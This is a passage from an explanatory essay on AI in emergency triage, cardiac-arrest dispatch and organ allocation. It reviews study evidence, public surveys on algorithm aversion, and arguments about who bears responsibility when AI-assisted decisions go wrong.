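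A before-and-after comparison is also a weak design. At the first department, the "before" period fell in the pandemic winter of 2020–21, when many people were avoiding hospitals, so some of the rise in visits would probably have happened anyway. The researchers acknowledge that unmeasured factors may have contributed. Two of the 2026 paper's authors are entitled to royalties from the tool and work for a subsidiary of Danaher, which owns Radiometer and paid for the research. Those interests don't make the figures wrong, but they are a reason for independent researchers to repeat the study.

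The financial results suggest why hospitals may buy such tools without waiting for evidence that they miss fewer sick patients. Revenue rose by $15.4 million. The researchers think most of a department's costs are fixed from a hospital manager's point of view, in which case $12.6 million of this was extra margin. If every additional visit costs as much as the average one, the gain was only $0.9 million. Under either assumption, the hospital earns more by seeing more patients.

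### Three or four false alarms for each case caught

Ashour (2026), a systematic review of 27 studies, is the broadest recent summary of the evidence. Only four of the studies, all of adults, were similar enough to combine when measuring how well models predicted who would become critically ill. Their pooled c-statistic was 0.874, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Four studies compared a model directly with conventional triage, and the model's c-statistic was higher in each, by 0.065 to 0.120.

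To give an idea of what this might mean in practice, the review models the effect on 10,000 emergency visits. AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients and would raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. If the low ends of the two ranges belong together, and the high ends too, the price of each extra case is:

45 ÷ 12 = 3.8 false alarms, or 120 ÷ 38 = 3.2 false alarms

Those pairings are only a guess, though a natural one. If 12 extra cases came with 120 false alarms, there would be 10 false alarms per extra case, and if 38 came with 45, there would be about 1.2.

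Three or four extra false alarms for each additional patient caught seem acceptable when a department isn't crowded. A department with 50,000 visits a year would catch between 60 and 190 people it now misses, with at most 600 more false alarms, or fewer than two a day. The California nurses were already overtriaging about 2,900 of every 10,000 patients, although that count includes many who needed fewer tests than expected. When the department is crowded, the same ratio can be too high, because a false alarm may take a bed from a sicker patient.

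Ashour nevertheless doesn't recommend routine use. The 12 to 38 cases are an estimate based on assumptions about how common critical illness is and where the threshold is set, and nobody has counted them in a real department. Results varied far more between the underlying studies than chance would explain, and the c-statistic in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.92. Few studies had tested a model on patients from other hospitals. Many didn't report how the model performed at a particular threshold, or whether a predicted risk of 10% meant that 10 in 100 patients became critically ill, and a hospital needs both to decide which patients to treat first.

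### Grading the software against people

Other researchers have tested whether a program agrees with human ratings, rather than whether it predicts patient outcomes. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024) describes a University of California, San Francisco study that used records of 251,000 adult visits. A language model estimated from clinical notes how urgently each patient needed treatment, and the researchers compared its estimates with the ESI levels that nurses had assigned. The university reported that the model was as good as a physician at picking who should go first. This result is useful to a hospital that wants to reproduce its nurses' ratings, but it can't show that the model would catch the third of critically ill patients whom nurses rate too low, because agreeing with a nurse's mistake counts as a correct answer on this test.

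Physicians' ratings make a somewhat better standard. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, a 2026 comparison covering about 1,500 patients, nurses matched the physician's level 53.1% of the time. The chatbot ChatGPT 4o matched it 76.1% of the time, and xAI's chatbot, Grok 3, matched it 47.0% of the time. The gap between the two chatbots was larger than the gap between either one and the nurses. Both models are now old, and newer ones may well do better, but a hospital can't assume that any well-known model will be good enough. The physicians' ratings are also opinions about urgency and may be wrong.

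A third approach is to predict an outcome the hospital will certainly record, such as admission. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* describes a model that researchers in New York trained on more than a million past visits. The researchers compared its forecasts of who would need admission with those of more than 500 nurses, across seven hospitals and nearly 50,000 visits. Combining the nurses' forecasts with the model's did not significantly improve on the model alone.

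That result counts strongly against the idea that the nurse, who can see the patient, must know something useful that isn't in the data. At least for predicting admission, whatever the nurses noticed was either already in the record or didn't help. The result is weaker evidence about urgency. A patient with a broken hip will certainly be admitted and can usually wait an hour, while the patient with the allergic reaction can't wait and may never be admitted. A nurse's glance probably helps most with patients like the second, and the accuracy of admission forecasts doesn't measure that help. Mount Sinai's model is better suited to finding beds early than to deciding who goes first.

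### Naming the disease

In the most publicized result of 2026, the Boston test already mentioned, OpenAI's o1 model diagnosed emergency patients more accurately than two physicians. The test measured diagnosis, not triage, although many headlines presented it as triage. Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency triage diagnosis trial* reports that there were 76 patients, so the model was right about roughly nine more of them than the better physician.

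*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the study with 79 cases, compared the model with physicians who read the same records at three points: on arrival at triage, after a doctor's first examination, and on admission. Two other physicians graded the answers without being told who had written them, and most of the time they couldn't tell. The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. By admission, the model was right in 82% of cases and the physicians in 70% to 79%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

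But a triage nurse has to judge how urgently a patient needs care, not name the disease. A nurse who suspects a heart attack when the patient has a blood clot in the lungs still assigns the right level of urgency. In the study's best-known case, a patient with a clot in the lungs was getting worse. The doctors thought the blood thinner was failing, while the model's answer correctly pointed to inflammation caused by lupus, an immune disease in the patient's history. This was impressive and could well have changed the treatment, but it would hardly have changed the patient's place in a queue, because someone with a known clot and worsening symptoms should be near the front under either explanation.

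Brodeur and colleagues make the same distinction. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept and note that emergency department decisions often depend more on triage, immediate treatment and where to send the patient than on diagnostic accuracy. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, complained in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the press release had wrongly described the task as making emergency room decisions.

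One of their smaller experiments comes closer to triage and got much less attention. The researchers gave an earlier version of the model teaching cases with only the information a triage nurse would have, then checked how many of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss were on its list. In the typical case it listed 92% of them, which was not significantly more than experienced doctors, trainees or the older GPT-4. Only 18 cases were usable, so the experiment could have missed a real advantage. Still, the model was clearly better at naming the most likely disease, but this experiment did not show that it was better at listing the dangerous ones, which is the skill triage needs to avoid leaving a patient with a heart attack in the waiting room.

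The model also worked from text alone, and it relied on a nurse having already seen the patient and chosen what to write in a few sentences about why they had come. Ewen Harrison, the surgeon who built the online calculator for the UK liver score, told reporters that such systems are starting to look like useful tools for a second opinion, particularly for making sure that doctors consider something important, which seems about right. David Reich of Mount Sinai, who wasn't involved in the study, told Michigan Public (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, 2026) that the open question was how to bring a tool this accurate into hospitals in a way that improves care.

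### The Copenhagen calls

When someone calls about a collapsed person, the dispatcher has to recognize quickly that the heart has stopped, so that the caller can start chest compressions. Researchers have already built a program for Copenhagen's emergency dispatchers to help with this. It transcribed each call and estimated every second how likely a cardiac arrest was. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the program gave no reasons for its estimates.

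*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) compared a machine-learning program with dispatchers on 169,049 calls, including 1,110 cardiac arrests. The program detected 85.0% of the arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers, and it was faster. But fewer than one in five of its alarms were real arrests, compared with more than half of the dispatchers'.

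The researchers then ran a randomized trial, which is rare in this field. When the program suspected an arrest, the trial randomly determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Among the calls that turned out to be arrests, dispatchers recognized 296 of 318 with the alert (93.1%) and 304 of 336 without it (90.5%). The difference could easily be due to chance, and dispatchers were no quicker with the alert. If they had acted on every alert they saw, they would have recognized the other 22 arrests in the alert group and recognized arrests about 20 seconds sooner on average.

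The trial had less chance of success than it seems, although people usually describe it as a case of humans ignoring good advice. It included only arrests that the program had picked up, and these were apparently the easier ones, because dispatchers without the alert already recognized 90.5% of them. Even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect an improvement of 10. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 7, so a modest benefit is still possible.

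Dispatchers weren't clearly wrong to ignore the alerts, either. Acting on every alert in both groups would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full emergency response, or 28 for each additional arrest caught. That would have raised the total number of ambulances dispatched by only 2.7%, which many people would accept to catch more cardiac arrests. But a dispatcher who has just seen four false alarms in a row may be less willing to act on the next alert.

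A triage model can be highly accurate and still have almost no effect in practice. The c-statistics in Ashour's review measure the accuracy of models alone, but in a hospital a nurse works with the model, and the only way to find out how well that works is to try it.

### When some patients must go without

In all these cases everyone eventually sees a doctor, but planners for a severe pandemic have to assume that some patients won't get what they need. New York State's 2015 guidelines for allocating ventilators relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys from 0 to 4 each. A higher total means more severe organ failure. Patients who scored above 11 would have the lowest priority, and a lottery would decide between patients in the same category. Doctors would repeat the assessment after 48 and 120 hours,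 and could take a ventilator away from someone who wasn't improving to give it to someone else.

As with kidneys, better forecasts would send more ventilators to people who would survive because of them, but some patients would still go without. Few people would notice that the score can start a patient on long-term dialysis with four points for kidneys that failed years before the pandemic. Because kidney failure is much more common among Black Americans, a rule that never mentions race would still push more Black patients toward the back of the line. The public should decide before a pandemic whether an old illness should count against someone in this way.

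### Randomizing the triage desk

The existing studies cannot establish whether triage software saves lives. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a review of research from 2020 to 2025, found only six studies to include. They had between 146 and 22,272 patients each, and the review describes them as observational studies, cross-sectional evaluations and trials of systems under development.

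A better trial would assign whole weeks in each department, by lottery, to one of three arrangements:

1. Nurses use the printed scale, with a note on the screen for patients who take insulin or have recently been in intensive care.
2. Nurses also see the software's suggested level and choose for themselves.
3. The software's level stands unless the nurse enters a different one and gives a reason.

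The first arrangement tests the software against the cheap remedy. Comparing the second with the third would show what delegation adds to advice. The Copenhagen program seems to have lost most of its value in the gap between the two. Reading the nurses' reasons for overriding the software would also show how often a nurse had seen a decisive fact that the software didn't account for, as in Meehl's broken-leg example, and how often the nurse was wrong.

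The trial should mainly measure how many critically ill patients waited too long. Doctors who don't know which triage arrangement was in use should decide who was critically ill. Counting tests and resources won't work, because the triage level a patient is assigned influences how many they receive. The trial should also record how long everyone else waited, because software could catch more critically ill patients by moving half of all patients to the front of the queue, which would not improve triage.

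A single large hospital system could probably find out within months whether the software reduces missed patients, and within a year or two whether it reduces deaths. The 21 California departments alone receive about 1.2 million visits a year. If nurses now miss 34% of the critically ill, as they did in California, and the software cuts this to 28%, a trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 930 critically ill patients in each group. That is 31,000 visits per group if the critically ill make up 3% of arrivals. Detecting a fall in deaths within 30 days from 1% of all patients to 0.9% would take about 148,000 visits per group. Assigning whole weeks to each group, instead of individual patients, would raise both numbers, perhaps by a lot.

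## What people distrust about these algorithms and what changes their minds

Even if such a trial showed that software misses fewer critically ill patients, some patients would still want a nurse to decide. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for preferring a human judge to an algorithm that performs as well or better. A person who rejects a program because they expect it to make more mistakes isn't averse in this sense, and good evidence might persuade them. A more accurate program won't resolve objections to something other than mistakes.

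### The newest surveys

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 American adults in March what they would prefer if it were proven that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than a human. Only 3% would rely solely on the AI and 14% solely on a human, while 81% wanted both. One of the university's computer scientists took this as a sign of distrust, which seems right about the 14% who would choose the less accurate reader. The 81% may think that two readers catch more than one, since respondents weren't told whether adding a human would make the reading better or worse.

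People also want to know when a doctor is using AI. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 for *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, and 72% thought it extremely or very important that a doctor or other provider tell them. 81% wanted to hear about AI that helps make a diagnosis, and 56% about AI that schedules appointments. While 21% were comfortable with the say they had over its use, 63% wanted more. Nearly half didn't know whether a provider had ever used AI in their care.

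Black adults were less likely than white adults to want to know about AI in diagnosis (64% against 86%), even though many Black patients lost years of waiting-time credit toward a transplant because of race-based kidney equations. The demand for disclosure doesn't seem to come mainly from the people whom medical formulas have harmed most.

Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) reports that 42% of 1,007 adults surveyed in January were open to AI as part of their own care, down from 52% in 2024. If the earlier sample was about as large, the drop is roughly twice the margin of error. Yet 51% of the same adults had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a medical professional, so at least 9% had done so without being open to AI in their care. This group may object less to AI than to someone else using it on them, which would fit Pew's finding that people want more say.

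The national trend doesn't follow AI's performance, which improved greatly over those two years, or its use. Between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Quinnipiac, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, while the share who expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. But answers to polls like these reflect many worries at once. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 56% to 70%, and someone who is anxious about work may well answer more negatively about AI in hospitals.

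The preference for human doctors predates the chatbots. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Rojahn, Palu and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 203 people in March 2021. Respondents strongly preferred that human professionals make medical decisions, even though they thought humans were more likely than AI to make culturally biased ones.

In aviation, survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,217 UK adults online for NATS's *Aviation Index 2025* (2025), 50% supported using AI to manage air traffic and flight routes. A year later Ipsos surveyed another 1,220, and 76% were uncomfortable with AI managing air traffic control "without human oversight", according to NATS's *Public sees aviation as vital to UK economy and global connectivity* (2026). At most 24% were therefore comfortable with it. If opinion changed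 little between the surveys, at least 26% of the public supports AI in air traffic control only with human oversight.

When Ipsos asked in 2025 about the disadvantages of AI in transport, 48% of respondents cited too little human oversight, 48% people losing skills or relying too much on technology, and 46% system failures. Only 29% cited not understanding how decisions are made. NATS doesn't report any question about TCAS, the collision-avoidance system whose instructions pilots must already follow over a controller's.

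Aviation professionals have similar reservations. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asked a group of them about eight hypothetical uses of AI. Their average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, and about two-thirds rejected at least one use, according to Aerospace Testing International. They too worried that human skills would decline.

### Who should get the liver?

In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (2023), Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues surveyed 172 laypeople in the UK. Most (69.2%) found it acceptable to use AI in liver allocation, and 72.7% said they would be no less likely to donate their own organs if hospitals used it. They expected AI to be more consistent and less biased than people. Their main fears were the "dehumanisation of healthcare" and that AI might overlook important nuances.

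Respondents said that accuracy, impartiality and consistency matter more in a decision-maker than empathy or whether the decision can be interpreted. Dawes and Kahneman claimed largely the same merits for formulas. Respondents were split over whether a program should learn from past allocation decisions or follow objectives set by people. Most thought that past and future drinking were relevant to priority, but that crime, future contribution to society, social disadvantage and gender were not.

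This was a pilot survey of 172 people, so the margin of error on the 69.2% is about seven points either way. People who answer online surveys for a research platform are also probably more comfortable with computers than most liver patients. They answered before the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith and the UK liver score, so few of them can have known that a formula was already ranking patients, or how it treated younger ones.

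The same people were less comfortable with AI the closer its use came to deciding who goes without treatment. On a scale from 1 (perfectly acceptable) to 7 (totally unacceptable), Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues found average ratings of 2.55 for AI in medicine generally, 2.99 for allocating medical resources and 3.26 for allocating livers. All three averages are on the acceptable side of the scale.

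### When the program performs better

Rolison, Gooding and colleagues (2024), in *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, tested whether performance changes people's minds. The 300 participants imagined 40 centers that decide the order in which patients see a specialist for non-urgent care such as physiotherapy. An independent panel had given each center one to five stars on four qualities: freedom from error, freedom from bias, intelligent judgment with good communication, and compassion. Half the participants read that staff ran the centers, and half that a computer program did.

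When both had the same star ratings, participants found staff somewhat more appropriate than the program, at 2.89 against 2.58 on a five-point scale. A program with four stars for freedom from error and three for everything else scored 3.00, slightly more than staff with three stars throughout, but giving the program five stars for compassion did not close the gap.

In the next experiment, 153 people saw how the program compared with staff and rated their preference on a scale from −3 (staff) to +3 (program). When the two performed equally, the average was −0.24, a slight preference for staff. The table gives the averages when the program was better on one quality and equal on the other two.

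| Program's advantage | Better than staff | Much better than staff |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent judgment and communication | +0.24 | +0.71 |
| Freedom from bias | +0.22 | +0.67 |
| Freedom from error | +0.33 | +0.89 |

Each step up in freedom from error moved the average by 0.56, so an improvement of less than half a step was enough to cancel the preference for staff. These participants were only weakly averse to algorithms.

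A final experiment with 310 people compared centers that had to follow fixed rules with centers that made their own. Participants were no more reluctant to let the program decide at centers that made their own rules. This conflicts with the expectation that the public will insist on public rules, though the researchers didn't tell participants who had written the fixed ones.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to kidney allocation. Patients in these scenarios waited longer for physiotherapy, and none of them died. Participants also accepted the panel's star ratings as fact, whereas real patients hear about a program's accuracy from the hospital that bought it or the company that sells it. Rojahn and colleagues describe conflicting work by Juravle and others, in which people read about diagnoses by a human doctor or an AI. Telling them that the AI had outperformed the doctor barely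 changed their trust in it. Perhaps a detailed comparison persuades people more than a general claim does, or perhaps people are more cautious about diagnoses than about waiting lists.

### Mistakes, minds and unusual cases

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for the remaining aversion. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey argued in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. Their participants forecast things like how well business students would do. Some first watched a statistical model make forecasts and learned how far off each one was. Everyone then chose whether to stake a bonus on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it forecast more accurately than the person.

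The participants gave up a better forecaster because it made mistakes, even though the person also made mistakes. Their reaction is somewhat reasonable, since a program repeats its mistakes and a person may learn from them.

If this explanation is right, people should have nothing against an algorithm they haven't yet seen fail. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that laypeople even gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. In *Watch Me Improve* (2021), Berger and colleagues found that people relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers until they saw them err, and that showing people the algorithm could learn offset the loss of reliance on it.

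Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offer another explanation in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). In nine studies, they asked people about machines making decisions in medicine, parole, drone strikes and driving. People objected partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel, and they objected even when the decision turned out well. This could explain why people found AI less acceptable for allocating livers than for medicine in general.

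The part about feeling fits badly with the studies of scarce care, however. Rolison and colleagues' participants believed that a program was very unlikely to have compassion, but they also gave compassion the least weight of the four qualities. The ability to think flexibly mattered considerably more to them. Their ranking of the qualities matched the order in which the stars swayed their judgments, which suggests that they understood their own reasons.

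In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offer an explanation closer to Meehl's broken leg. They argue that people expect a machine to treat them as an average case and miss whatever is special about them. They offered students a free stress assessment by either a doctor or a computer, and described both as equally accurate. 40% signed up for the doctor and 26% for the computer. In other experiments, people who considered themselves unlike others were the most resistant, and resistance shrank when the care was for an average person instead of themselves.

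Mark Pezzo and Jason Beckstead objected in a 2020 commentary that patients do prefer AI when it is better than the human. Longoni and her colleagues replied that resistance to AI is one of several considerations, and that a large enough advantage can outweigh it. After that reply, the two sides hardly disagree, and Rolison and colleagues' results are consistent with both.

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the broadest attempt to settle the matter, is a meta-analysis of 163 studies. People preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than humans and that the decision didn't need tailoring to the individual. If either condition was missing, they tended to prefer a human. A study's result therefore depends heavily on the task the researchers chose, which probably explains much of the disagreement between studies.

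Personality explains much less. In the first study in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2018), people who cared more about being moral were more willing to let computers decide, but this did not hold in the second study. Willingness was linked to particular moral values in the second study, but not in the third. Age, empathy and willingness to take risks made no consistent difference.

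### Acceptable for the list, unwelcome in the consulting room

In a small UK sample, 69% accepted AI in liver allocation, while only 42% of Americans were open to AI in their own care. If both figures held for one population, at least 27% of people would accept AI in liver allocation without being open to it in their own care.

Someone could sensibly hold both views. When several patients want the same liver, impartiality protects you, because a surgeon who can make an exception for you can also make one for somebody else. But you have no rival when a doctor is treating you alone, so attention to your particular case can only help. Longoni and her colleagues' finding that people resist AI less when choosing for an average person than for themselves is consistent with this.

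But respondents in Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues' survey found AI more acceptable in medicine generally than in allocation, so allocation itself is not what makes people accept AI. The two surveys' results more likely differ because the questions were about a policy in one and "your care" in the other, and because the countries and samples were different. Researchers could test this by asking the same people about both kinds of decision and randomly varying whether the patient is the respondent or a stranger.

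General questions about AI also seem to get more negative answers than specific ones. Society for Risk Analysis' *Study Finds Most People Trust Doctors More than AI* (2025) reports two nationally representative surveys. In one, only 17% trusted AI as much as a human expert to diagnose health problems. In the other, people read about a system that checks images of the cervix for early signs of cancer, and most saw great potential in it and were more excited than afraid. Scribner (2026), in *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics*, likewise reports that specific uses make skeptics more trusting. The 17% may be out of date, because only about a fifth of the respondents had used ChatGPT, and by June 2026, 51% of American adults used AI chatbots (Pew Research Center, 2026).

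### Does a human veto reassure people?

Transplant patients consistently want doctors to continue making the decisions. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, cites studies in which UK recipients were open to AI but wary of its unsupervised use for high-stakes tasks. Sassi and colleagues (2026) found that kidney transplant patients and the people supporting them wanted AI to inform physicians without replacing them.

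A human veto matters less in experiments than these answers suggest. Kramer and colleagues described 18 kinds of decision, from prison sentences to a car's following distance, to 296 people in three studies. They told some that a human could override the computer and others that nobody could. In all three studies this made no significant difference to whether people wanted a computer to decide.

One reason may be that each participant read only one version. Someone who reads about a computer making decisions may assume that a person could step in, whereas a survey question that mentions missing oversight draws attention to it. Each study also had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest effect.

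In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that far more participants chose to use a model when they could slightly adjust its forecasts. The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. Being able to make such adjustments could help persuade triage nurses or dispatchers to use a program. It offers less to patients, because the surgeon would decide whether to reject a liver.

### Explaining and getting used to it

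People tend to think they understand how a doctor decides but not how a program does. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge showed in *Understanding, Explaining, and Utilizing Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that this understanding of doctors is partly an illusion. When people tried to explain a doctor's reasoning, they discovered how little they knew. A brief explanation of how the algorithm worked made people more willing to use it. Such explanations were also effective in real advertisements for an app that checks for skin cancer.

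An explanation can therefore raise acceptance without showing whether the program is accurate. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues' respondents valued accuracy above interpretability, which seems the better priority. Patients still need explanations so they can find faults, as Meredith did with the liver score.

Experience is the remedy with the most confusing evidence. In Kramer and colleagues' studies, people were more likely to want computers to make a decision if they had heard of computers making it. To test whether familiarity was the cause, the researchers gave 177 people a short article about kidney exchange and asked for their preferences before and after. On average, people moved about half a point toward computers on a five-point scale. The study had no comparison group that didn't read an article, so some participants may just have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.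 But their views on other decisions moved much less, which suggests that this wasn't the whole explanation.

An article that only mentioned that computers *could* run the exchange had a clear effect. Adding one supporting fact, such as that some exchanges already used computers, made the effect weaker and less reliable. The researchers suspected that a single piece of evidence made people notice what was missing, and they tested this with 154 more people. Those who imagined learning from a trusted authority that exchanges already used computers moved 0.78 points toward computers. Those who also imagined learning that there wasn't enough data to tell whether computers did better moved 0.29 points toward humans. This may help explain the suspicion of SMART, which the FAA extended nationwide with few published results.

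Outside the laboratory, familiarity often fails to produce trust. Airliners have flown on autopilot for generations, but Wynns (2024) found in a study of 885 people that passengers felt less safe with an autopilot in certain flight conditions. Passengers don't see the autopilot at work, however, so they have little experience of it. Knowing more about AI seems to strengthen both excitement and concern. Among Americans who told Quinnipiac they knew a great deal about AI, 12% were very excited about it and 50% very concerned, compared with 3% and 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

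Evidence of accuracy looks like the best of these remedies, though Juravle's result suggests that simply announcing that an algorithm is accurate may not work. Unlike the others, this remedy also has the advantage of persuading people only when the algorithm's accuracy can be shown.

### Trust and trustworthiness

People can trust a person or thing whether or not it is trustworthy. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that institutions should aim to be trustworthy and give people the means to judge whether they are. She argues against aiming for more trust as such, because trusting the untrustworthy does harm.

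For about three years, patients with liver cancer had good reason to distrust the UK score, under which they rarely received a liver, and a campaign to build confidence in it would have made matters worse. A better goal is trust that rises and falls with performance. Rolison and colleagues' participants did well by that standard, favoring the program more as its ratings improved and less as they worsened. The article that moved people toward computers without giving any evidence would have built just as much trust in a bad program.

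The American Society of Transplant Surgeons instead recommends that clinicians speak for reform and explain the system, because its *general population survey results* show that the public trusts clinicians more than systems. Surgeons have an obvious interest in that recommendation. A likable messenger can raise trust in a bad rule as easily as in a good one, and in the out-of-sequence scandal, people did the damage by departing from the formula.

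Patients can't measure an allocation program's error rate themselves. In the experiments, an independent panel measured it and published star ratings, but few hospitals can show patients anything comparable.

### What distrust can cost

Distrust can lead to deaths if it keeps people away from a better service. Suppose 1,000 people have a treatable disease, a doctor's test detects 80% of cases, and a program's test detects 90%. If people came forward at the rates in Longoni and her colleagues' stress experiment, the doctor would see 400 of them and find 320 cases, while the program would see 260 and find 234. Even a perfect program would find only 260. People would probably take a disease such as cancer more seriously than a free stress check, so the gap in attendance might be much smaller, but a hospital that looked only at the test's accuracy would miss it.

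Patients in an emergency department don't usually choose how the nurse ranks them, so the danger there is that staff ignore an algorithm's good advice, as some of the Copenhagen dispatchers did. Too much trust also harms people, and some of the 51% of Americans who made an important health decision with AI alone will have relied on it too heavily.

The fear about organ allocation algorithms is that people will stop donating. If a new program deterred 5% of American donors, hospitals would have to cut the share of kidneys that go unused from 29.3% to 25.6% to transplant as many as before, because the share used would have to rise from 70.7% to 74.4% (70.7% ÷ 0.95). A program that placed kidneys much faster might achieve that, but one that only improved the matching would result in fewer transplants.

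There is little evidence about how many donors an algorithm would put off. In Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues' survey, 27.3% of respondents didn't rule out being less likely to donate. That is an upper limit on how many said they would be less likely, and people often don't act on what they tell a survey. *Trust in Organ Allocation Systems and Attitudes Toward Organ Donation*, a study of 104 kidney patients and 74 relatives, found that those who distrusted the allocation system were less willing to donate. But someone who distrusts hospitals in general might give both answers, and the study wasn't about algorithms. The researchers also report that relatives trusted the system significantly less than patients did (52% of relatives had limited trust, against 41% of patients), but an ordinary statistical test on those numbers suggests the difference could easily be chance.

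Most people don't know that software is involved. In *Assessing knowledge and perception of artificial intelligence in solid organ transplantation*, only 20 of 218 French transplant patients were aware of any use of AI in their field. Donation rates so far are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the public learned more. The dispute over the UK liver score put an allocation formula in the news in November 2023. Researchers could compare how often British families agreed to donation before and after that month, and check whether consent fell further in places where the story got more coverage.

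## Who answers for a wrong decision, and does human oversight help?

When a nurse sends a patient with a heart attack to the waiting room, the family knows whom to ask. If software suggested the patient's urgency level, the hospital can blame the developer, the developer can blame the hospital, and both can blame the nurse who accepted the suggestion. The usual remedy is to keep a person in charge who can override the software. That person is supposed to catch the software's errors and answer for any that get through, but may do one without the other.

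### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do. We hold people responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and had some control over what happened. The operator of an ordinary machine knows from the manual what it will do, and so answers for using it, while the manufacturer answers if it does something else. This division fails for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because the manufacturer can't foresee what it will learn and the operator doesn't choose what it does.

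One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, intended for places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which means it tells some healthy people that they have one. Such a mistake can cause great distress and expense, but the designers deliberately chose the less dangerous kind of error, and Matthias doesn't think they deserve blame if they were open about the program's limits. He rejected the idea of having an expert check every diagnosis, since a clinic with an expert to spare wouldn't need the program. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept the gap in responsibility.

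Little of this applies to the formulas that rank transplant patients. The five-year limit in the UK liver score worked as its planners intended, and a patient group had warned them about it. It applies more to machine-learned triage tools, because nobody can predict which patients they will misclassify. But a hospital can estimate how often this happens, and that may be enough foresight for someone to be held responsible.

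A responsibility gap can also arise without machine learning. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that each has a reasonable excuse. In the case of the race-based kidney equations, laboratories reported the adjusted results, hospitals used them, and the network's policy allowed it. The error is now well known, yet UNOS is still contesting a lawsuit over it.

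Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also separate blame from other kinds of responsibility that can be missing, such as a public body's duty to explain its decisions. When the health service told Sarah Meredith that she wouldn't understand the liver score, she lacked an explanation, which she could have had without anybody being at fault. They think missing blame matters too, because people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to prevent harm, and their victims are less likely to get compensation.

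### Answerable in advance

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a chapter in a 2025 Cambridge handbook, argues that people can be responsible for harm even if they had no control when it happened. Its example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and badly injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure, but is responsible because they chose to drive knowing that one was possible. Likewise, someone who knowingly uses an unpredictable machine is responsible for the kinds of accident it was likely to cause, even without knowing when they would happen or who would be hurt.

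In the chapter, responsibility falls first on the user, such as the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon. This fits the driver better than a triage nurse, who usually didn't choose the software and may not be free to refuse it. The managers who bought the tool and set its threshold are the people in a hospital most like the driver. According to the chapter, there may still be no one to hold responsible when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

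In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) accept that AI can create responsibility gaps. In their example, a radiologist suspects that a tumor is malignant, but a program with a better record than his rates it as benign with high confidence. He defers to the program and orders no biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer. Blaming him seems harsh, since deferring to the more accurate program was reasonable. Lang and colleagues would divide the responsibility, with developers anticipating errors and preventing repeats, and hospitals and their staff explaining decisions to patients and answering for the harm.

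This division is sensible because each party does the work it is best placed to do. But it is voluntary, so a company can decline if its lawyers advise against admitting anything. According to *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), by default developers call their systems mere tools, hospitals point to the marketing, and clinicians bear liability however they use the advice. In *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) prefer overlapping legal duties, so that one party might have to report a fault even if another has to fix it. They acknowledge that this could discourage innovation and wouldn't close every gap.

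### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation by damaging the person's.

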